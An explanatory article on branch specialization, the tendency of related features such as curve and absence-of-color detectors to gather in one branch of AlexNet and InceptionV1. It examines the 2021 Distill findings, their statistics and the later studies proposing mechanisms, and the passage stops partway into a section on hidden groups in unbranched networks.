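# Branch Specialization (Voss et al., 2021): why features group by branch in AlexNet and InceptionV1

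## What is a branch, and what did the 2021 article claim?

Some image-recognition networks have layers split into several parallel parts, called branches. After training, neurons in such a layer that detect one kind of thing, such as curves or the absence of color, tend to sit together in one branch instead of spreading evenly across all of them. This pattern is called branch specialization, and it appears during training without anyone programming it in. The name comes from *Branch Specialization* (2021), an article by Chelsea Voss, Gabriel Goh and colleagues in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Its main examples are AlexNet (2012) and InceptionV1 (2014), two networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories.

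### Layers, neurons and features

AlexNet and InceptionV1 are both convolutional networks. Each takes in an image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this across the image to produce a map, called a channel, of where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, which move four pixels at a time and produce 96 channels. The second layer processes those channels much as the first processed the three colors. In an ordinary layer, every filter takes all of the previous layer's channels as input.

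Writers on this subject use "neuron" in two ways. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reserve the word for one channel at one position in the image. *Branch Specialization* uses it for a whole channel, meaning one learned filter together with its responses at every position. InceptionV1 runs the same neurons on every patch of the image, as Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. The block mixed3a has an output grid of 28 by 28 positions, so the network evaluates each neuron there 784 times for a single photograph.

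A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, though a single neuron is often enough. Its standard example is a set of neurons in the block mixed3b that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a later block of InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The evidence for branch specialization comes largely from counting neurons as though each carried exactly one feature, which is therefore an approximation.

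A neuron family is a group of neurons in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The curve detectors are a family because each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Researchers group neurons into families by hand, based on what activates each neuron and how it connects to its neighbors, and they are more confident in some groupings than others.

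Researchers can see what a neuron in the first layer detects by plotting its weights as a small color picture, because those weights apply directly to pixels. Deeper in the network, the weights apply to other neurons, and a plot of them means little by itself, so researchers usually use feature visualization. They start from an image of random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's response, adjust the pixels to increase that response, and repeat this many times. The final image shows something that strongly excites the neuron. According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, this has an advantage over searching a photo collection for images that excite the neuron, because it separates what causes the response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

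It can also mislead. Without extra constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing in a real photograph, so researchers add constraints, such as jittering the image slightly between steps. Even then, a single image may show only part of what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from the block mixed4a, where the first visualization of one neuron suggested the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. More varied visualizations, and then real photographs, pointed to fur texture instead, though one of the photographs showed a spoon of about the right color. A label such as "curve detector" or "fur detector" is therefore a judgment, and how well supported it is depends on how much work went into it.

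### Two networks with branches

Voss and colleagues define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information processed in parallel with it. The outputs later join, so the layers that follow receive both the branch's output and the parallel information.

Branching makes a neuron's position in a layer meaningful. In an unbranched layer, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, because swapping neurons 7 and 200 along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. In a branched layer, this is true only of swaps within a branch, because different branches receive different inputs. It therefore makes sense to ask which branch a feature is in. If the kind of feature made no difference, a branch with an eighth of the layer's neurons would contain about an eighth of the features of each kind. Branch specialization is a departure from that even distribution.

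AlexNet was split into branches because it was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had GPUs with 3 GB of memory each and a network of 60 million parameters, so they put half of the neurons on each of two GPUs. To limit traffic, they let the GPUs communicate only at certain layers. Neurons in the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers take input only from the same GPU, while neurons in the third take input from both.

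The filter sizes show the arrangement. Layer 1 outputs 96 channels, but each layer 2 filter is 5 by 5 by 48, so it covers only half of them. Each layer 3 filter is 3 by 3 by 256, which covers all of layer 2's output. Layer 4 filters have a depth of 192, half of layer 3's 384 channels.

AlexNet therefore branches twice. The first pair of branches starts at layer 1, where both halves receive the full image, and ends at layer 3, which takes input from both branches. The second pair runs from layer 3 to layer 5 and ends at the fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Within a pair, the two branches have the same number of neurons and the same filter sizes, and before training they differ only in their random initial weights. Yet Krizhevsky and colleagues noticed that, after training, the first-layer filters on one GPU were largely insensitive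 to color, while those on the other were largely specific to it.

(The two-GPU network chose the right category more often than a one-GPU version did, by 1.7 percentage points. That version had half as many neurons in most of its convolutional layers, though, so the comparison reveals little about what the split itself did for accuracy.)

In InceptionV1 the branches are there by design. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, called the network GoogLeNet, and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. It contains nine so-called Inception blocks, one after another, each with four branches that all read the same input:

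- The 1x1 branch applies filters that look at a single position and only mix the channels there.
- The 3x3 branch applies filters that cover three positions by three.
- The 5x5 branch applies filters that cover five by five.
- The pooling branch first keeps the strongest response in each small neighborhood, then applies 1x1 filters to the result.

At the end of the block the network concatenates the four outputs, which means that it stacks their channels into one long list, and the next block reads the whole list. The first three blocks go by the names mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, and a suffix picks out a branch, so that mixed3b_5x5 is the 5x5 branch of the second block. The branches differ a good deal in width, as the figures from Szegedy and colleagues show:

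| Block | 1x1 | 3x3 | 5x5 | Pooling | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |

The 5x5 branch is a small part of each block, with 12.5% of the neurons in mixed3a, 20% in mixed3b and about 9% in mixed4a. Its filters also take the most computation to run, so the designers put a bottleneck in front of them, a layer of 1x1 filters that cuts the number of channels. The bottleneck reduces 192 input channels to 16 in mixed3a, and 256 to 32 in mixed3b. In mixed3a, going straight from 192 channels to 32 with 5x5 filters would take 153,600 weights, while going through the bottleneck takes 15,872. The 3x3 branches also have bottlenecks, but much wider ones, with 96 channels in mixed3a and 128 in mixed3b.

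The bottleneck also makes the 5x5 branch a sequence of layers with its own internal channels. Those 16 channels feed only the 5x5 filters of mixed3a, so neurons in other branches can't use them. All 32 neurons in the 5x5 branch take the same 16 numbers as input at each position.

Szegedy and colleagues based InceptionV1's mix of filter sizes on a theoretical proposal to build a network layer by layer, grouping units with strongly correlated outputs and giving each group a unit in the next layer. They expected most of these groups to sit at a single place in the image, where 1x1 filters would cover them, and a smaller number to be more spread out and so need larger filters. They chose the particular sizes more for convenience than out of necessity, and they thought it an open question whether the network's success had anything to do with the principles behind it. Unlike AlexNet's two branches,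 which have identical filters, InceptionV1's branches differ in filter size, so a family of features could gather in a 5x5 branch because it needs a wide filter, and the branch's isolation might have little to do with it.

### The article and its claims

*Branch Specialization* appeared on 5 April 2021 as part of the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a set of features in a network together with the weights that connect them, and the series aimed to understand InceptionV1 by tracing these circuits neuron by neuron. Distill presented the articles as early, exploratory research and published comments by invited experts beside them. Two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, wrote the comment on *Branch Specialization*.

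*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) calls the small scale of this work one of the major limitations of circuits. A network like InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and a list of what each one does would fall far short of explaining the whole network. Voss and colleagues compared the thread's work so far to studying tiny veins, and wanted to know whether networks had anything like organs. They presented branch specialization as one of three "structural phenomena", which are patterns larger than a circuit.

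The other two have articles of their own. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how a layer comes to contain many transformed copies of one feature. The ten curve detectors, for instance, are rotated versions of one another. Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of many vision networks. Petrov and colleagues described it three days after *Branch Specialization* came out.

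*Branch Specialization* has six authors: Voss, Goh, Nick Cammarata, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah. All but Voss had also co-written *Zoom In* while working at OpenAI. Olah was the first to notice the grouping. Schubert had built an early version of what became OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website with visualizations of every neuron in several much-studied vision networks. His tool let people page through a layer's neurons quickly enough to notice the grouping. Olah also devised the article's analysis of networks without branches and wrote a first draft. Voss wrote the published article from that draft, with Olah's help.

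The article makes three main claims:

- Specialization also occurs beyond the first layer, the only place where earlier literature had discussed it, and it affects both simple and complex features.
- The same specializations recur when researchers retrain a network, change its architecture or train it on a different collection of photographs.
- The groups already exist, implicitly, in networks that have no branches, and adding branches only makes them visible.

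Voss and colleagues apply the first claim broadly, saying that specialization can occur even in residual networks, a later and very common design without labeled branches. The second claim extends an idea from *Zoom In*, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, to the larger arrangement of those features. The third is the most ambitious because it ties the grouping to what networks learn from photographs, while the first two would hold even if the grouping were a side effect of cutting a layer into pieces.

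## Which features gather in which branch, and could it be chance?

AlexNet is the easiest case to interpret because its two branches have the same design. Krizhevsky and colleagues published all 96 first-layer filters, 48 from each GPU, as small color pictures. Most of the color-insensitive filters on one GPU are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and width. Most of the color-specific filters on the other are blobs, which respond to broad patches more than to fine detail.

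The split appeared in every run, whatever random weights the network started from, though color could end up on either GPU. A lucky starting point might produce such a split once, but not every time. Filter size can't be the cause either, since all 96 filters are the same size. However, Krizhevsky and colleagues didn't give the number of runs, and they judged the filters by eye. The split may also not occur in quite every network of this kind. In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) trained networks whose branches stay apart through all the convolutional layers, and color separated from shape in most of them.

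Voss and colleagues used feature visualization to show that the split continues in AlexNet's second layer. This is expected, because each neuron there takes input only from its own GPU, so the neurons that follow the black-and-white filters receive very little information about color. The second layer therefore provides only weak independent evidence.

In AlexNet's later branches, "Branch Specialization" reports something more like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each in one branch or the other, than a single divide. It warns that this apparent pattern might be noise. If neurons were split at random between two equal branches, five similar neurons would all land in the same branch one time in 16, so about three of fifty such clusters would look perfectly sorted by chance.

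### The 5x5 branches of InceptionV1

A small branch makes a better test, since few members of any family should land in it by accident. Voss and colleagues found their clearest cases in the 5x5 branches of InceptionV1:

| Branch | Neurons in branch | Neurons in block | What gathers there | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a_5x5 | 32 | 256 | Black-and-white versus color detectors | 9 of 9 |
| mixed3b_5x5 | 96 | 480 | Curve-related features | 30 of 30 |
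| mixed4a_5x5 | 48 | 512 | Complex shapes and 3D geometry | None made |

The nine neurons in mixed3a detect the absence of color. Such a neuron can work almost entirely by inhibition, with nearly all of its large weights negative and connected to color detectors in the previous layer, so that it fires when none of those colors is present. Earlier layers compare one color with another, and the network starts to compare color with no color in mixed3a.

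The curve-related group in mixed3b includes double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as the ten curve detectors. The same branch has more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which are built from the same parts as curves, but Voss and colleagues give no counts for these. The curve result has held up in Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which used a method that doesn't treat each neuron as one feature and found curve features among the most concentrated in this branch.

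All nine absence-of-color detectors in mixed3a are in mixed3a_5x5, where they make up 28% of the neurons, and all thirty curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in mixed3b_5x5, where they make up 31%. The remaining neurons in both branches do other work.

The claim about mixed4a is much weaker. The researchers had no full list of families for that block, so they had nothing to count. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, also thought that its 5x5 branch seemed to specialize in 3D geometry, but this is hardly a second opinion, because most of them also worked on *Branch Specialization*. One of their examples shows how hard a count would be. Neuron 406 of mixed4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, until one sees that the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Whether it belongs with curves or with 3D geometry is up to the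 person doing the sorting. (Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, later reported specialization in the 5x5 branches of mixed4a and the four blocks after it.)

### The odds under random placement

Suppose that training scattered features over a block at random, with no regard to branches. The first of the nine absence-of-color detectors would then have a chance of 32 in 256 of landing in mixed3a_5x5. If it did, 31 places would remain there out of 255 in the block, and so on down to the ninth. Multiplying the nine chances gives

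32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 = C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is about 1 in 400 million. On average, random placement would put only one of the nine in the branch.

For the curve-related neurons, the same calculation gives C(96, 30) / C(480, 30), or about 2 × 10⁻²³. Here random placement would put six of the thirty in the branch. Voss and colleagues state the two results as upper bounds, less than 1/10⁸ and less than 1/10²⁰, and both are correct. (Some plain-text copies of the article lose the superscripts and show 1/108 and 1/1020, which would be far weaker claims.)

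These figures depend on how the researchers chose and defined the families. They noticed the pattern while browsing neurons and calculated the odds afterwards, for the cases that had stood out. With enough families and branches to look through, some groupings will stand out by chance. But even if the researchers had in effect checked a thousand combinations of family and branch, the chance of finding one as extreme as the mixed3a result would still be at most 2.5 in a million.

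The hand-made families are a bigger worry, since some are little more than categories of convenience. Anyone who looks through a block in order also sees the neurons of one branch side by side. That could have led people to put neighbors in the same family and overlook similar neurons further away. Shuffling the neurons and having someone sort them without knowing their branches would guard against this, but Voss and colleagues don't report doing so.

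Even so, chance could explain the grouping only if the sorting errors were large. If the researchers had missed three absence-of-color detectors elsewhere in mixed3a, the true count would be 9 of 12, and random placement would produce a count at least that lopsided about 4 times in 10 million. The curve result also holds without the looser members of its group. The ten curve detectors alone would all land in mixed3b_5x5 by random placement about once in 14 million tries, and their label is unusually secure. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to check one of them, and the team also tested the family on artificial curves of many orientations and radii.

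The calculation treats each neuron as a separate draw, so it rules out only that the members of a family are placed independently of one another. If curve-related neurons always formed together, in a branch chosen at random each time a network trains, all thirty would still share a branch, and it would be the 5x5 branch in perhaps one network out of four or five. The tiny probabilities are good evidence that families stay together, but they don't explain why this family is in the branch with the widest filters.

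### The filter-size objection

Curve detectors might gather in the 5x5 branch even if the branches could exchange information freely, because curves are extended shapes and a 5x5 filter covers more of an arc than a 3x3 filter does. Voss and colleagues raise this as a confounding factor.

Voss and colleagues also describe the 5x5 branch as the smallest in its block, and suggest that specialization is clearest in small branches. The widths that Szegedy and colleagues list don't quite fit that description. The 5x5 branch is the smallest in only one of the nine blocks, mixed4a. It ties with the pooling branch in seven others, including mixed3a, and is 50% larger than the pooling branch in mixed3b. The pooling branches would therefore make a useful comparison. If small size were enough for specialization, they should have families as distinct as those in the 5x5 branches, but Voss and colleagues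 give no counts for them.

To address the objection that filter size alone explains the grouping, "Branch Specialization" compares two neighboring blocks, mixed3a and mixed3b, which work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. The 5x5 branch in mixed3a has no curves, and the one in mixed3b has no color detectors. If filter size alone decided where features go, both branches should contain the same kinds.

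This argument is stronger because mixed3a does have curve detectors, but they formed outside the branch with the widest filters. Cammarata and colleagues traced curve detectors through four consecutive layers and found that those in mixed3a resemble those in mixed3b in many ways. Another mixed3a family also fits the argument. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Circuits thread than *Zoom In*, describes about fifteen neurons that fire where fine texture on one side meets coarse or blurred texture on the other. According to the article, these neurons read the previous layer through a bottleneck and 3x3 filters, even though comparing two sides of a patch seems to call for a wide filter. The absence-of-color detectors have 5x5 filters, although they don't need to compare two sides of a patch.

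But all of this counts only against the view that filter size alone determines how features group. The two blocks receive different inputs, since mixed3b takes the output of mixed3a, which already represents curves and the absence of color. A wide filter might therefore be more useful for color in one block and for curves in the next. The curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b don't, and this difference might matter. Perhaps removing that second response takes a wider filter. The 5x5 branch also has the narrowest bottleneck in each block, so the branches differ in more than filter size.

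Retraining InceptionV1 with the same filter size in every branch and counting the curve detectors again would directly test how much filter size contributes to the grouping. Voss and colleagues report no such test of the curve family, so the question is open for InceptionV1.

### Branches with identical filters

Features can group by branch even when all the filters are the same size. There were already signs of this in AlexNet, but they were judged by eye. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, measured the grouping in a variant of AlexNet whose first layer has 32 branches of two filters each, all the same size. The branches merge in pairs at each of the next four layers, and the last two join only at the fully connected layers. Tamura trained 16 copies from different random weights and scored every first-layer filter for how selective it was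 for color and for orientation.

In all 16 networks, two filters' similarity on these scores depended on how soon their outputs met. Filters in the same branch were generally the most alike. Differences in color selectivity rose abruptly for pairs whose outputs met only at the fully connected layers, the same large divide between color and shape as in AlexNet. Filters in the same branch also tended to prefer similar orientations and hues, but less reliably. How soon their outputs met had a statistically significant effect on similarity in preferred orientation in 11 networks and in preferred hue in eight.

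These networks had the right category among their top five guesses only about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 82% for the original AlexNet, so they are better evidence of what isolated branches can do than of what a good network needs.

In the workshop paper *What Matters in Branch Specialization*, Li and Deza (2021) deliberately varied the design of the branches. They used artificial 32-by-32-pixel images, each containing one Gabor pattern, and trained small networks to estimate two properties of the pattern at once. Each network had two branches that both received the whole image and joined only at the output layer. After training, Li and Deza disabled one branch at a time by setting its output to zero and measured how much worse the estimates became.

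In their first experiment the branches were different. One was convolutional, which suits the detection of edges, and its natural task was to estimate the angle of the stripes. The other was fully connected, so each of its first-layer neurons took input from every pixel, which suits the simple averaging needed for the second task, average color. ("Color" is a generous word for it. The images have a single channel, so the network was really estimating average brightness.)

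In all ten runs, each task went to the branch that suited it. The error on the angle task was 0.0074 with both branches working, and disabling the fully connected branch didn't change it. Disabling the convolutional branch raised it to 0.3367, the same error as with both branches disabled, so the fully connected branch contributed nothing to that task. The brightness task relied on the fully connected branch instead, even though that branch had only about a third as many parameters as the convolutional one. Changing how much each task counted in training didn't change which branch handled it.

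Li and Deza then used two identical convolutional branches, with angle and stripe size as the tasks. The branches still specialized, but less completely. These are the average errors on the angle task in each setup, where the "main" branch is the one that mattered more for angle:

| Branches and training | Runs | Both working | Other branch disabled | Main branch disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
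| Different branches, tasks together | 10 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
| Identical branches, tasks together | 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical branches, tasks alternating every epoch | 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical branches, tasks alternating every 10 epochs | 5 | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

When the branches were identical and both tasks were combined, disabling the less important branch raised the error about sixfold. The results also varied widely between runs, and in some runs both branches processed the angle.

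This makes a mixed explanation plausible for InceptionV1. Separating the branches can be enough to make them specialize, and where their designs differ, the design can determine what each branch specializes in. Curve features could group together because of the branching, and do so in the 5x5 branch because of its wide filters. But Li and Deza's results may not carry over to InceptionV1, because their branches divided two separate tasks and stayed apart until the output, whereas InceptionV1 has one task and its branches rejoin at the end of every block.

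In the experiment behind the last two rows of the table, Li and Deza switched between the two tasks instead of training on both together. They also added a method that protects weights important to the task the network has just left. When the task changed every epoch (one pass through the training images), the branches specialized completely. When it changed every ten epochs, both branches contributed to both tasks, although each task still relied more on one branch. Switching every twenty epochs did not weaken the specialization further. But the networks trained in ten-epoch blocks were much worse at the task, with an error about thirteen times as large even when both branches were working. Poorer learning may therefore explain some of the weaker specialization.

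## Why would features sort themselves by branch, and why the same way each time?

*Branch Specialization* suggests two ideas about how training sorts features by branch. A feedback loop inside each branch could make related features gather there. The same groups might also form in networks without branches, which would explain why the same split recurs. Voss and colleagues tested the second idea, though only in early layers, and presented the feedback loop as an intuition.

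### The feedback loop

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop between the early and late parts of a branch. The early part learns features that the late part can use, and the late part tends to learn features that it can build from the early part's features. Suppose a network has two branches, A and B, with the same two-layer structure, and A's random starting weights make its first layer slightly more sensitive to color than B's.

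1. Neurons in A's second layer receive a slightly better color signal than those in B's, so training strengthens their connections to A's color-sensitive filters.
2. Training changes a first-layer filter more when later neurons rely on it more. The stronger connections therefore speed up the improvement of A's color filters.
3. Better color filters make color useful to more neurons in A's second layer, which start to build on it too.
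4. As A handles more of the color, fewer of the network's mistakes are ones that B could fix by learning color. B's filters change mostly in response to other mistakes.

Related features would group together because they are built from the same simpler features. A circle detector and a spiral detector can both use detectors for short curves, but only if those are in the same branch. Voss and colleagues also reason that when parts of a network can exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features close together, since they probably have more to share.

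The loop needs two learned layers in a row. AlexNet's first pair of branches has them, and so do the 3x3 and 5x5 branches of InceptionV1, where the bottleneck feeds the larger filters. The 1x1 branch has only one learned layer, and each neuron in it reads the block's whole input directly, so it doesn't depend on what its neighbors in the branch have learned. Yet *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports that the 1x1 branch of a later block, mixed4d, carries a large part of that block's color features. A loop inside the branch can't be the cause there, but color features may form in that branch because they don't need a wider filter.

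### How a small lead grows

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) worked out the mathematics of a similar process in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. Their networks have parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, without replacing negative totals with zero. This makes the networks far less capable than AlexNet but makes their training simple enough to analyze with equations.

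In this model, a feature is one independent pattern linking the inputs to the correct outputs. Suppose a pathway has D layers of weights, each of which passes on the feature with strength p. The whole pathway then passes it on with strength p^D. During training, p grows at a rate approximately proportional to

p^(D−1) × (the part of the feature that the pathways together still lack)

The missing part is the same for every pathway, so only p^(D−1) can make pathways grow at different rates. This factor creates the feedback loop, in which each layer grows faster when the other layers in its pathway are stronger.

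Let p start at 0.11 in pathway A and 0.10 in pathway B, and let training continue until together they represent the feature fully. The rule gives these final shares:

| Layers of weights (D) | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 7 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With two layers, both strengths grow by the same percentage at each moment, so A's 10% lead in p never widens, but with three or more layers it does. D includes the layer that takes the pathway's output as input, so a 1x1 branch corresponds roughly to D = 2, and a branch with two learned layers to D = 3.

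Simulations by Shi and colleagues showed the same trend. At depth 2, two pathways divided the features roughly evenly. The split was already uneven at depths 3 and 4, and by depth 7 each of the largest features was concentrated in one pathway. The trend also held when the researchers added the nonlinear steps that real networks use.

But each feature in this model develops independently and ends up in a branch by chance. The model can therefore explain why a feature ends up in one branch, but not why thirty curve-related neurons end up in the same one. To explain that, the model would have to let features share parts.

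The equations also assume that training changes the weights in tiny steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that large steps can undo the concentration. A solution with a feature in a single pathway is "sharp", meaning that small changes to the weights raise the error steeply. Large steps repeatedly overshoot such a solution, which gradually moves part of the feature into the other pathways until the solution is flat enough for training to settle. Sharing a feature equally between two pathways makes the solution about 21% less sharp at depth 3 and 46% less sharp at depth 20. The step size determines how many features spread out again, and the strongest spread first.

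Kim and Lee saw the same thing in a small nonlinear network, but they didn't test image classifiers. AlexNet's color split was still there at the end of training, so any rebalancing there wasn't enough to erase it.

### Competition over the remaining errors

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, looked at competition between branches without assuming that the layers are linear. Their branches have identical designs and different random starting weights, and the network's output f is the sum of the branch outputs v₁, v₂ and so on. For one training image and one weight w in branch k, the gradient, which tells training how to change w, is

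∂L/∂w = ∂vₖ/∂w × ∂L/∂f

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The first factor is the branch's own sensitivity, or how much its output changes with w. The second is an error term that all the branches share. If L is half the squared error, for instance, the error term is f − y, where y is the correct output.

When the network gets an image exactly right, the shared term is zero. The image then no longer changes the weights in any branch, including branches that contributed nothing to the answer. If one branch solves a group of images early, the other branches get no further training from those images.

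This is exact only for a perfect fit, and Brokman and Gilboa accept that trained networks rarely fit most of their data perfectly. For images the network doesn't fit perfectly, they argue that training settles because the sensitivity factor is zero for most weights. Each branch could then reach a stable state without disturbing the others. This part rests on assumptions about the gradients, and they leave it as a conjecture.

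They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each of the network's 16 branches was a smaller version of ResNet18, a standard residual network, with about 80,000 parameters instead of 11.2 million. After training, some branches specialized in particular classes, while others added almost nothing to the output. Branches also specialized within classes. One gave its most confident predictions for close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another for pictures of their whole bodies.

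Silent branches also appeared in a much simpler experiment with one neuron per branch and four training examples. In one run with 20 branches, only three were active. Adding branches made training succeed more often, but the number of active branches stayed almost constant.

These networks are quite unlike InceptionV1. Each of their branches is a small classifier that stays separate until the end, where the network adds its scores for the ten classes to those of the other branches. InceptionV1's branches are far shorter and differ from one another in design, and the network stacks their outputs instead of adding them, so the next block can weigh each neuron separately. The CIFAR-10 branches also specialized in kinds of pictures, whereas InceptionV1's branches group features such as curves. The test makes competition between branches a plausible cause of specialization, but doesn't show that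 competition put the curves in mixed3b_5x5.

### When separate modules don't specialize

Separating parts of a network doesn't always make them specialize. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained small networks made of two modules, with dense connections inside each module and a variable number between them. The network received two handwritten digits and had to output one or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even. The ideal division of labor was for each module to recognize one digit and send the other module only whether that digit was odd or even.

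In the first experiment, each module had 25 neurons and received only its own digit. Even with just a ninth of the possible connections between them, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. The researchers measured it in three ways, including disabling a module and checking which digit the network could no longer recognize, and all three showed the same trend. (Their 2021 draft, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had concluded that imposing a modular structure was sufficient, provided the separation was extreme.)

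In further experiments, the modules specialized less when the two digits tended to be the same, because recognizing one also gave information about the other. They specialized more when neurons or connections were scarce.

Branches within an Inception block have no connections to one another, which is a stricter separation than any in this experiment. But they all read the same input, and Béna and Goodman found much less specialization when both modules saw both digits. In that case, module size mattered most, and the modules specialized once neither was large enough to recognize both digits alone. This fits the clear specialization in InceptionV1's 5x5 branches, which have few neurons and very narrow bottlenecks. However, the experiment used two tiny modules reading digits, so its results may not carry over to a network that classifies photographs.

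### Why the same split returns

None of these mechanisms explains why AlexNet always separates color from black-and-white. If a small random lead alone determined the split, one AlexNet might separate features by color and another might separate horizontal edges from vertical ones.

Voss and colleagues found the color split in retrained AlexNets and in other architectures whose first few layers they divided into two branches. The split appeared in those other architectures even when they were trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Voss and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained or how they judged the split. Branches that specialize in curves also seem common, but the evidence is anecdotal, and mixed3b_5x5 is the only such branch they studied carefully.

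Branch Specialization bases its explanation on networks without branches, which also learn Gabor filters and color filters in the first layer. Perhaps the color filters already connect mostly to one set of neurons in the second layer and the black-and-white filters to another, with only weak connections between the two groups. Splitting the layers into branches would then put each group in its own branch, because that cuts the fewest useful connections. The feedback loop could still sort features into branches, but the data would determine which features are grouped together.

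To look for such groups, Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and arranged them in a matrix with one row for each first-layer neuron and one column for each second-layer neuron. They replaced every weight with its absolute value, so that a strong inhibitory connection counted as much as a strong excitatory one. Then they applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into its main patterns, ordered by size.

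A small example shows how this could reveal two groups. Suppose each layer has four neurons, and connections have strength 3 within a group and 1 between groups:

| First-layer neuron | To neuron 1 | To neuron 2 | To neuron 3 | To neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Color 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Black-and-white 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Black-and-white 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

SVD breaks the sixteen numbers into two patterns that add up to the original 3s and 1s. The larger pattern is 2 everywhere and captures only the overall strength of the connections. Its singular value, which measures its size, is 8. The smaller pattern, with a singular value of 4, captures the split. It is +1 within the groups and −1 between them. The average of all sixteen numbers is 2, so subtracting it first would remove the larger pattern and leave only the split.

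In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated color filters from black-and-white ones. The second largest seemed to be frequency, meaning how fine or coarse a detail each filter responds to. A copy of the network trained on Places gave similar results. The labels on the plots, "color?" and "frequency?", are tentative.

The meaning of the color pattern depends on whether the researchers subtracted an average. Absolute values are never negative, so without this step the largest pattern mainly reflects how strongly each neuron connects overall. If the black-and-white filters had larger weights to every second-layer neuron, that pattern would separate them from the color filters even if no groups existed. The text of *Branch Specialization* doesn't specify whether the researchers took this step, but its credits list the method as "weight PCA", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally starts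 by subtracting averages.

A more basic problem is that almost any matrix, even a random one, has a largest pattern. The explanation requires weak connections between the groups, but Voss and colleagues report neither singular values nor a comparison with shuffled weights, so it's unclear how weak those connections are.

The frequency pattern did lead to a prediction. If branches follow divisions that already exist, then splitting the first layer into more than two branches should separate features by frequency as well as by color. The researchers built a small ImageNet network with four branches in the first layer and a design close to InceptionV1 after that. The branches came out like this:

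- high-frequency, black-and-white
- mid-frequency, mostly black-and-white
- mid-frequency, color
- low-frequency, color

The SVD suggested this result before the researchers looked for it, which is encouraging. But color and frequency didn't vary independently. No branch specialized in fine color detail or in coarse black-and-white patterns, so the four branches could also lie along a single scale from fine and colorless to coarse and colorful. That would be a more gradual version of the AlexNet split, where the color filters were also coarser.

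The evidence for existing groups is thin because it comes from a few networks, covers only their earliest layers, and relies on people judging filters by eye. Voss and colleagues also didn't run a similar test for curves, so they don't show that curve features would form a separate group in an unbranched version of mixed3b.

### Other searches for hidden groups

*Branch Specialization* cites two studies of modular structure in ordinary networks. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) later extended one of them in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. Like the SVD test, they used absolute weights, but unlike it, they also compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons in each network and each copy into 12 groups, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them.

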